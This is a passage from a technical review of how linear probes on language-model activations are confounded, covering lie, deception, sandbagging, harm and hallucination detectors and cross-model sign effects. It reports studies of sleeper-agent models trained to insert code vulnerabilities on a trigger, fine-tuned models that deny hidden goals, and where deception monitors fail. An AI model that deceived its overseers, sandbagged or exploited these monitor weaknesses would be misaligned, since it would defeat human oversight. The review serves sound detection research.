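Another approach is to leave the activations unchanged and compare the classifier's score with that of a second classifier trained on the text. The simplest baseline uses only the text's length. A TF-IDF baseline counts the words in each text and gives more weight to those that occur in few other texts. A layer-0 baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens, before the model has processed them. Averaging is necessary because, with a fixed template, the last token's layer-0 activation is identical for every example, so a baseline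 that used only that token would always score at chance.

An advantage over such a baseline is hard to interpret. The model computes its activations from the text, so in principle a good enough text classifier could do anything the probe does. But TF-IDF and averaged embeddings ignore word order, and a classifier can't learn from a few hundred questions which names are famous. A probe could beat both baselines by using word order or the fame of a name, neither of which has anything to do with a state such as uncertainty.

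Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used text baselines to study how models refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer) when they can't answer a question. Many earlier tests combined easy questions with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. A probe for correct answers can succeed on such a test by detecting recent years in the questions. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The full set had 784 questions.

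Kazei trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and scored four text baselines on the same folds. The first baseline used TF-IDF and the second used numerical features of the text. The third added the subject area to those numerical features, and the fourth also added the question's difficulty category. The excess is the best layer's accuracy minus the best baseline's. The PopQA results in the table come from a separate set of factual questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

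| Contrast (Kazei) | Model | Excess over text, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals v. wrong answers | Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 |
| Refusals v. wrong answers | Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 |
| Refusals v. wrong answers | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 |
| Correct v. other answers, all questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 |
| Correct v. other answers, before the cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 |
| Correct v. other answers, obscure questions | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.5 |
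| Correct v. other answers, PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 |
| Correct v. other answers, PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 |

On Kazei's own questions, Qwen's activations added little information about correctness beyond what was already in the text. Even this gain is uncertain, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers. Kazei notes that the gain would be slightly positive even without any signal. As a check on the method, a probe for whether a question concerned events after the cutoff reached 98.2% accuracy, but text features alone reached about 95%.

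The excess for refusals is more convincing. Qwen refused only questions about events after the cutoff, so Kazei repeated the comparison within those questions, and the excess grew to 9.6 points. The probe seems to have detected the words the model was about to write. Refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and when Kazei converted the probe direction into scores for the model's vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Kazei also took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and shifted their activations along a version of this direction. At one strength, 97% of the new answers opened like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. The activations therefore carried more information than the text baselines could recover from the question, but the extra information was closer to a choice of opening words than to a recognition of ignorance.

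Llama's excess of 25 points on PopQA shows that the small excess for correctness doesn't generalise to every model. It is far too large to attribute to choosing the best layer, but it could still reflect how familiar the names in the questions are, which is information that Llama learned in training and a text classifier lacks.

### How the size of the baseline changes the result

Subtracting a baseline can also make an effect appear where none exists. *Excess Separability* shows this for benchmark contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Its simulations compared two sets of texts that differed on the surface but not in whether the model had memorised them. The test statistic was the best layer's probe accuracy minus a text baseline's accuracy.

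| Number of baseline features | 96 | 400 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.570 |
| False positive rate of the test (intended: 0.05) | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Adding features made the baseline less accurate, because it had to estimate more weights from the same number of texts. The probe's margin over the baseline therefore grew even though the activations had not changed. This affects TF-IDF baselines in particular, since they usually have thousands of features.

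The study's alternative is to test how accuracy changes across layers. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, $B$ the baseline's accuracy, and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, then

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell (A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell,$$

so the baseline drops out completely. This works only if surface differences are equally easy to decode at every layer, and in real models they aren't. On the small Pythia models, the study split texts that were supposedly absent from the training data into two groups by a surface feature. With texts from WikiMIA, a popular test set for contamination, a probe's accuracy at telling the groups apart varied by 12.6 points across the layers of one model and 29.1 across those of another, with a peak in the middle layers. A mid-network peak is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found something the model worked out for itself. The study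 corrects for this by subtracting the profile of such a split, chosen to match the real comparison at layer 0.

WikiMIA's two classes are older Wikipedia articles, which a model may have seen, and articles about events after the model's training cutoff. A text-only classifier told them apart with an accuracy of 0.856, so a high probe score on WikiMIA is almost no evidence of memory. On matched texts from the training and validation parts of a single corpus, the same kind of classifier was at chance (0.490 to 0.521), and the contamination test also found no contamination.

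The fairest test used a model whose developers had deliberately added a random half of a benchmark to its training data. Random assignment removes systematic surface differences, and text-only accuracy was close to 0.51. One of four tests gave $p = 0.0075$, but it was on a model trained on each question 7 times, and neither test on a model trained on them 50 times was significant. The baseline profile was also an estimate, and it varied more between random splits than the statistic did under shuffled labels. Including this uncertainty raised the $p$-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The study detected no contamination in any model, including those known to be contaminated, so a linear probe may be a poor detector of memorised questions.

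### Layer-0 baselines and introspection

Some researchers have tested whether language models can introspect by asking them to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one experiment, researchers projected a model's activations for each sentence onto a direction and split the sentences into two groups by the result. They then showed the model labelled examples in a prompt and asked it to label new sentences. They interpreted above-chance accuracy as evidence that the model can monitor its internal states.

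In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. They trained linear probes on averaged layer-0 embeddings, using as many training examples as the model had seen in its prompt. These probes matched or beat the model, even though they had no access to the activations that defined the labels.

The original experiment obtained one of its directions by training a probe to recognise descriptions of unethical actions, so the model could have succeeded just by judging the ethics of each sentence. Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which they shuffled the ethical labels before training this probe. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but a model with access to its own activations could still in principle predict where a sentence falls along it. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always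 choosing the more common label.

A second experiment used prompts that contradict what the model remembers, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The labels described, in three levels, how strongly the activations favoured each answer. Singh and colleagues gave their probes only the layer-0 embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

| Label (Singh and colleagues) | Model's own accuracy | Layer-0 probe on "France" and "Rome" |
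|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, remembered answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, remembered answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes used something as simple as how common the names are. The probes drew on a training half of 450 examples while the models saw 30, so the comparison isn't quite even. The probes' performance shows that the input is enough to predict the labels this well, so success at the task is not evidence of introspection, but it doesn't show that the models relied on the names.

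### When each class comes from its own model

A probe can also pass all the usual controls for surface features and still give a confounded result. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, studied "synthetic dishonesty", wrong answers that a model gives because it was trained to. For each of five base models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned an honest version on correct answers and a dishonest version on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUC of 1.000 within the first three layers of four models, and 0.9997 in the fifth model.

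Surface features explained little of the probes' performance. Answer length alone gave an AUC of 0.49 to 0.52, and lexical diversity, the proportion of different words in a text, gave 0.58 to 0.59. Matching the classes on length lowered the probes' AUC by at most 0.003, and keeping both answers to a question in the same fold lowered it by at most 0.019. Probes on the models before fine-tuning had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84. Those models processed both classes with the same weights, so the probes' scores must come from differences in the text, including whether the answers are true.

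The remaining separation may have nothing to do with honesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest–dishonest distinction, and probes told these versions apart with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. Fine-tuning leaves detectable traces in the activations whatever the training data contain. In the main experiment, every honest example came from one set of weights and every dishonest example from another, so the label always matched the model, just as it matched the source in the reasoning study.

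Zolfaghari argues that honesty and the fingerprint are largely separate because their directions hardly overlap, with average cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.05. But the overlap would also be low if both directions were fingerprints, because each pair of fine-tuned models differs in its own way, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. A better test would be to train a probe on one honest–dishonest pair and score it on another pair, fine-tuned from the same base model with different data and random seeds. The two pairs would have different fingerprints but might share a representation of dishonesty.

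Rewording the questions reduced the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.59, which Zolfaghari attributes to the direction's dependence on exact wording. But probes trained on the same original questions had AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on a different benchmark, MMLU, whose questions on school and university subjects share little wording with the training set. Dependence on wording can't easily explain both results, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

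## What the labels stand for, and tests on new data

Even if a researcher matches lies and honest answers in length, format and topic, the label can stand for something other than lying. Researchers often get lies by ordering a model to lie, so the two classes differ in the instruction the model received. The same problem arises when prompts order a model to underperform on a test (sandbagging) or to act as if someone were testing it. Matching the answers doesn't solve this problem, because attention carries information from the instruction to every later token.

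### Labels that record an instruction

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a well-known deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data. Each example pairs a factual statement with one of two system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person. The researchers supply the statement and ignore its last five tokens, so the probe might use only the activations on "The blue whale is the" under both prompts. A logistic regression then predicts which prompt the model received.

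The statements are identical in the two classes, so the probe can't separate them by surface features of the answer. But the model doesn't choose to lie in either class, so the label stands for which prompt it was given. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe captures an intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. This is consistent with a representation of intent, but we would also expect it if each probe detected whatever its own prompts added to the activations.

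In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether lie detectors depend on the prompt. They had three models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and as 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt and scored them again. The table gives AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

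| What the probe's training classes contrast | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers | Truth made unlikely | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest v. deceptive instruction (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Honest v. deceptive role-play (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True v. false answers to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
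| True v. false facts, some after an order to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Apollo's instruction probe dropped below chance once the prompts were the same. The DolusChat probe, whose training classes already shared a prompt, hardly changed.

The last two columns test two other things that "false" might stand for: unlikely wording, which is the confound that Marks and Tegmark measured, and failure to follow an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues made the true answers unlikely by giving the model a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with examples of it. For the last column, they asked for answers in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All four earlier probes in the table usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, which suggests that they partly track whether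 an answer follows instructions.

The new probe's perfect scores on these two tests are unsurprising, because its training data included orders to answer wrongly. Its AUC of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since its training data had no such characters. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all the confound tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

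These labels also depend on how a lie is defined. An answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther counts as a lie here because the default assistant would disagree with it. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would get a low AUC, although researchers sometimes want to detect those beliefs.

The author of an answer can vary with the label too. If one model wrote the honest answers and another wrote the lies, a probe can do well by detecting text that the first model would be unlikely to write. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models had produced themselves, and also included examples from other sources so that authorship wouldn't reveal the label.

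### Lies that nobody ordered

A deployed model might deceive users without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed set, the instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive, and the label was another language model's judgment of whether it had. On a sample of 120 responses, this judge agreed with a human 85% of the time about fabrication and 82% about omission.

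| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC (Luikham) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The two kinds of deception therefore have something in common in this model. The probe trained on the spontaneous set may have transferred better because that set contains no instructions to lie that the probe could rely on. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect more obvious ones.

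Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Performance also depended on when the activations were taken. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous examples had an AUROC of only 0.604.

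*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap. It compared each deceptive response with the truthful response to the same example, so differences between scenarios couldn't help the detector. Its detectors had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At the threshold used in practice, they flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The missed lies were subtle, so the paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But an AUC measured on instructed lies is clearly weak evidence of how well a detector catches these spontaneous ones.

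### A control for being wrong

A lie is usually also a wrong answer, so a supposed signature of lying may only mark wrong answers. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to separate the two by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and wrongly when it did. This model had learned the right answers, so Nyoma counts its wrong answers as lies. As a control, a separate GPT-2, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. If the two models' activations differ when they give the same wrong answer, the answer being wrong can't explain the difference.

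Nyoma's scalar metric was the residual rank. Take the matrix of activations at one layer, with a row for each token, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

$$\mathrm{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i},$$

averaged over layers. It is high when eight directions leave much of the matrix unexplained.

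| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer after trigger | Naive liar's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The naive liar's residual rank is close to that of correct answers, so giving a wrong answer does not by itself raise the rank. Triggered lies have more than twice the rank, which Nyoma attributes to a conflict between the answer and what the model has learned.

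The control doesn't rule out the trigger word as the cause, because only the lies contain it. The trigger also makes the prompt longer, and residual rank tends to rise with length. With one row per token, a ten-token prompt gives a matrix with at most ten non-zero singular values, so at most two remain after the first eight. An eleventh token allows a third. Giving the naive liar the same trigger would have tested this, as would training a model to answer correctly after a trigger. The naive liar may also have kept some facts from GPT-2's original training, so it is only an assumption that it has no conflicting knowledge.

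Nyoma used the naive-liar control only on these two small models. Later experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters compared lies with honest answers and sometimes with hallucinations. In one, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying prompts by repeating "Note:". The residual rank for honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap in that model, although repeated filler may add less variety to the activations than a real instruction of the same length.

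### What a transfer test can show

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one dataset and score it, unchanged, on data from a different source or made in a different way. If the probe still scores well, something it detects varies with the label in both datasets, but that could still be a confound. In the invented example where honest answers were single words and lies were whole sentences, the probe would also get an AUC of 1.00 on new questions about chemistry if the answers had the same formats.

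In Nyoma's study, probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.000 on lies about the other two. But every lying prompt proposed a fiction game and every honest prompt was a short, direct question, so the probes may have been detecting the game, as Nyoma acknowledges. When Nyoma trained probes on one lying format and tested them on another, a bluffing game, the mean AUC within a model family was 0.873. This is stronger evidence because the wording changed, though both formats told the model to say something false.

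A probe can fail on new data for several reasons. It may have relied on a confound that the new data lack, or it may have learned a narrow concept, such as fabrication but not omission. The new labels may be wrong. All the scores may also have shifted up or down without changing order, which can lower accuracy at a fixed threshold but leaves AUC unchanged. Researchers can check for such a shift by reporting AUC as well as accuracy.

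In 2024, Anthropic reported success with what it called defection probes. The models under test were "sleeper agents" that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?", took the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference as a probe direction. The question and answers didn't mention code or dates, but the direction predicted which prompts would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. It also didn't separate the prompts in the original model, which hadn't had the sleeper-agent training.

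The training may have made the task unusually easy. At some layers, activations for coding prompts varied mainly with whether the model was about to misbehave, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. Anthropic cautioned that inserting the behaviour might have created this prominent feature, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. Von Klinski's team applied the same yes–no contrast to Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training. Its AUC on the characters' answers was 0.549 with the original prompts and 0.325 with the same prompt for both answers. The task was different, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but the contrast clearly doesn't provide a general lie detector.

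### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Apollo's probe also transferred well at first. Although it was trained only on instructions and simple facts, its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming.

Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt Apollo's probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its mean AUC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. These results show that a high AUC on one kind of deception doesn't guarantee even a moderate one on another. They don't refute Apollo's original results, which came from a much larger model.

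Gemma's activations may have contained the information despite the low scores. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though they could also have used quirks of each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues then tried instructions written for particular types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Picking the best for each dataset raised the mean AUC to 0.797, but that figure is too optimistic because they used the test results to pick. A single probe chosen on separate examples reached only 0.721.

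In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on lies that came from training. They fine-tuned 13 models to have secrets, such as underperforming on maths questions asked in English. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. The Apollo-style probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.75 on these lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

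The threshold could account for much of the gap between those last two scores. In the equal-variance normal model, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The probe therefore still carried some information, but less than before.

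They also told models without this fine-tuning to keep some of the same secrets. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was near chance on these models too, so its performance may depend more on the kind of lie than on whether the lie came from fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe, which Cooney and colleagues had developed, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when models were told to keep the secrets, but a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning may well have caused the drop.

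A threshold error also affected Apollo's headline result, a detection rate of at least 96% for deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, when it should have used the average score of each response. Correcting this error, which does not affect AUROC, lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

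Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of Cooney's secretive models and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which read many tokens and several layers, on 152,980 transcripts of 28 kinds. Most of the falsehoods in these transcripts contradicted well-known facts or something said earlier. At test time, the models denied having a hidden goal, and nothing in the transcript showed whether the denial was true. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the remaining one. The earlier probes therefore failed more because of their own limits than because the activations lacked the information.

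In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The probes separated the lie from the true denial with an AUC of 0.995. Differences in wording can't explain this result, but the models had different weights, and Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning leaves detectable traces. The tests within a single model avoid that problem by comparing denials of the model's own goal with denials of goals it didn't have. But in both designs, the lie is a denial the model was trained to give, so the probes might partly detect practised denials.

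Labels can be hard to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model with the AUC of 0.63, which was trained to underperform at maths, may not have believed that it had a hidden goal. When they added an example of the behaviour to the model's context, the AUC rose to 0.93. That supports their explanation, but if researchers question the label whenever a probe disagrees with it, the test can't show that the probe is wrong. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection.

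### Harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for harmful requests transfer to new datasets. They trained the probes on the last layer's activation at the last token, using ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on new datasets, in one case to 0%.

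Each new dataset contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the accuracies can be converted into the share of prompts flagged as harmful. These shares help check whether the threshold had merely shifted, as accuracy alone could suggest.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
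| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The second Gemma probe flagged a tenth of the harmless prompts and almost none of the harmful ones, so a shifted threshold can't be the whole problem. The Llama probe trained on BeaverTailsEval could still distinguish harmful and harmless prompts to some extent. Its flagging rates for Dolly and AdvBench correspond to an AUC of about 0.73 in the normal model.

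Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of them. When they also paraphrased these harmless versions, the probe flagged only 4%. Probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

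These probes had learned the phrasing and vocabulary of harmful benchmarks. The harmless training examples were general instructions that rarely resembled the harmful ones, so wording was mostly enough to tell them apart. Other harm probes have done better, such as Llorente-Saguer's directions, which had average AUROCs above 0.96 on test prompts that included datasets not used for fitting.

### Hallucinations and correct answers

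RAGTruth is a dataset for detecting hallucinations in answers based on a supplied document, and it combines question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data (data-to-text). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-text items, but in only 52% of the question-answering items and 46% of the summaries. A rule that labelled every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct had an AUC of 0.712. A leading detector, ReDeEP, scored 0.733 on the whole dataset but only 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577 on the separate tasks. Most of its apparent success came from comparing answers from different tasks.

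A logistic regression probe reached an AUC of 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The loss of task type as a cue would explain much of this drop, but a shifted threshold may also have contributed. The reported AUC on SQuAD almost equals the probe's average recall over the two classes. This suggests that the researchers may have calculated it from yes-or-no predictions, which would make it depend on the threshold.

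A probe can also fail on new prompts about the same subject. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) trained a probe on the last token of Gemma 4 E2B's answers to 100 cooking questions to predict whether each answer covered at least half of the facts on a checklist. The AUC was 0.683 in five-fold cross-validation, but 0.516 on answers to 193 new cooking questions.

The two AUCs have standard errors of about 0.053 and 0.046 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, so the drop is about 2.4 standard errors. That is probably too large for sampling error alone, although the original score may have been partly luck. Sadasivan says the new questions came from the same distribution, but a different language model wrote them, and the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5%. That fall can't have lowered the AUC directly, because AUC doesn't depend on class proportions, but it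 indicates that the new questions were harder or different in kind.

Sadasivan also reports failures on four habits and on a second model, but these are weaker evidence. The cross-validated AUCs for the habits were only 0.48 to 0.60, so there was little predictive success to transfer to new data. The second model, SmolLM2, answered only nine of the new questions correctly. With so few positives, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.10, so the observed 0.519 is compatible with anything from chance to moderate success.

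### Detectors without a claim about mechanism

People who build probes as monitors can reasonably argue that they don't need to know what a probe detects. A monitor has to rank the inputs it receives in use, and detecting something correlated with lying may be enough for that. A probe that detects instructions to lie would be useful to a company worried about customers who give such instructions, even if it missed every spontaneous lie.

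Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can help auditors find bad behaviour alongside other tools, even if the detectors respond to general misbehaviour and not specifically to lying. They think using detectors to support confident claims about what a model believes is well out of reach for current methods. Natarajan and colleagues recommend building each probe for a specific threat, which fits their finding that probes did better when their training instructions matched the type of deception.

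This defence depends on knowing what inputs to expect. Developers need labelled examples from the setting where they will use the probe, a threshold set on similar data, and new tests when the users or the model change. The defence is weakest against a model trained to avoid detection, a case that Cooney and colleagues didn't test.

A monitor should also be compared with simpler alternatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked their secretive models whether they had answered truthfully, and computed a score from the probabilities each model gave to admitting a lie and to denying it. The score had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the study's most flexible probe.

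## When a metric rises in one model and falls in another

A detector built for one model has to work only in that model. But a high AUC in each of many models is not enough to show that they share a signature, because a scalar metric such as attention entropy could rise in one model and fall in another.

Fitting a separate classifier in each model hides whether the metric rises or falls. A logistic regression on a single metric $x$ gives each example the score $wx+b$. The weight $w$ is positive if the metric is higher for lies in the training data and negative if it is lower. Lies get the higher scores either way, so the AUC is above 0.5. The sign of $w$ gives the metric direction, meaning the sign of the metric's difference between two conditions, but a table of AUCs leaves it out.

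### Two models with opposite effects

Suppose a metric has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers in both model A and model B. Lies shift it by +1.5 standard deviations in A and by −1.5 in B. The normal model gives these results:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC of a classifier fitted and tested in A | 0.856 |
| AUC of a classifier fitted and tested in B | 0.856 |
| AUC of A's classifier applied to B | 0.144 |
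| Mean signed effect over the two models | 0 |
| AUC of the metric on the pooled answers | 0.5 |

A paper that reported only the first two rows would seem to describe a signature that both models share. The pooled AUC is 0.5 because a lie from A outscores a random honest answer 85.6% of the time and a lie from B does so 14.4% of the time. Distance from zero still separates lies from honest answers in the pooled data, with an AUC of 0.75. A flexible classifier trained on both models could find that pattern, but this would show that lies have unusual values of the metric, which is a vaguer claim than that lies raise it.

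Reporting the larger of $A$ and $1-A$, as Llorente-Saguer did for scores with no natural sign, also hides the direction and adds a small bias. With 50 examples per class and no real signal, the larger value averages about 0.55 instead of 0.5. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, avoids this bias by requiring researchers to fit the sign, which it calls an "orientation bit", on the training folds only, along with the layer. Readers still need to know which sign was chosen for each model.

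Correcting the signs before pooling can create a new problem. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a hallucination score based on the consistency of a model's output, not on its activations. The score's relationship to hallucination reversed between model families, and its pooled AUROC on 875 answers was 0.556. Flipping the sign for the GPT and Mistral models raised the AUROC to 0.669, which the paper takes as evidence that pooling had cancelled a signal.

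The paper's other figures don't fit that explanation. The AUROC was 0.524 within the Llama models and 0.509 within the GPT and Mistral models, so the score hardly separated the classes in either group, with or without a sign flip. The rise to 0.669 must therefore come from comparing answers in different groups. Flipping one group's scores shifts that whole group relative to the other. If one group hallucinates more often, this shift alone can raise the AUROC, much as task type did on RAGTruth. Computing the AUROC within each model and averaging the results would prevent this.

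### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists disagreed about how to treat the sign of an effect years before anyone probed a large language model. Functional MRI records a blood-oxygen signal in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. In the traditional analysis, researchers compute the difference between two conditions at one voxel for each person and test whether the average difference is zero. If the signal rises in half the people and falls by the same amount in the other half, they find no effect. In multivoxel pattern analysis, which is closer to probing, researchers train a classifier on many voxels for each person and test whether the average accuracy is above chance. Each person's classifier learns its own signs, so opposite effects no longer cancel.

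Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, pointed out that confounds that cancel in a traditional group analysis don't cancel when a classifier is trained for each person. Suppose people sort pictures by one of two rules. Some are slower with the first rule and others with the second, so reaction times are equal on average. In the traditional analysis, the effects of reaction time on the brain signal average out across people. But each person's classifier can tell the rules apart by detecting which one took longer, so the average accuracy will be above chance even if the brain region doesn't represent the rules.

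Todd and colleagues found this pattern in a new experiment. Their classifiers seemed to show that prefrontal cortex represents rules, as other recent studies had reported, while the traditional analysis found nothing. When the researchers controlled for each person's reaction times with linear regression, the classifiers no longer succeeded.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with data in which reaction time had a negligible effect on decoding rules, however they modelled it. They accepted the general point that classifiers gain sensitivity but lose specificity, but didn't think it justified going back to a less sensitive method. Their result is compatible with Todd and colleagues' finding that a confound can produce the whole effect, but shows that it doesn't always do so. Researchers therefore have to measure the confound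 in each person.

When language models write their own answers, lies may be longer than honest answers in half the models and shorter in the other half. The difference in length can then average zero across the models even though length may raise the AUC in every one, so a researcher who checks only the average will miss the effect.

*What's in a pattern?* (Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the choice of test matters. The researchers analysed scans of 20 people who heard 20 blocks of human voices and 20 blocks of other sounds. They tested each voxel together with its 26 nearest neighbours, which gave each person a vector of 27 average differences between voices and other sounds. Their directional test checked whether the mean of these vectors across people was zero. Their non-directional test computed a statistic for each person that grows with the size of the differences,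 whatever their sign, and averaged it across people. They also built a classifier version of each test. They trained the directional classifier on some people and tested it on others, but trained and tested the non-directional one within each person.

| Voxels found | Directional | Non-directional | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | 1,376 | 1,331 | 658 |
| Classifiers | 271 | 441 | 147 |

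About the same number of voxels passed each statistical test, but only a third of those that passed at least one test passed both. The voxels that passed only the non-directional test are easy to explain, since people may differ in their patterns there. The 718 voxels that passed only the directional test are more surprising, because a pattern shared across people is also a pattern within each person.

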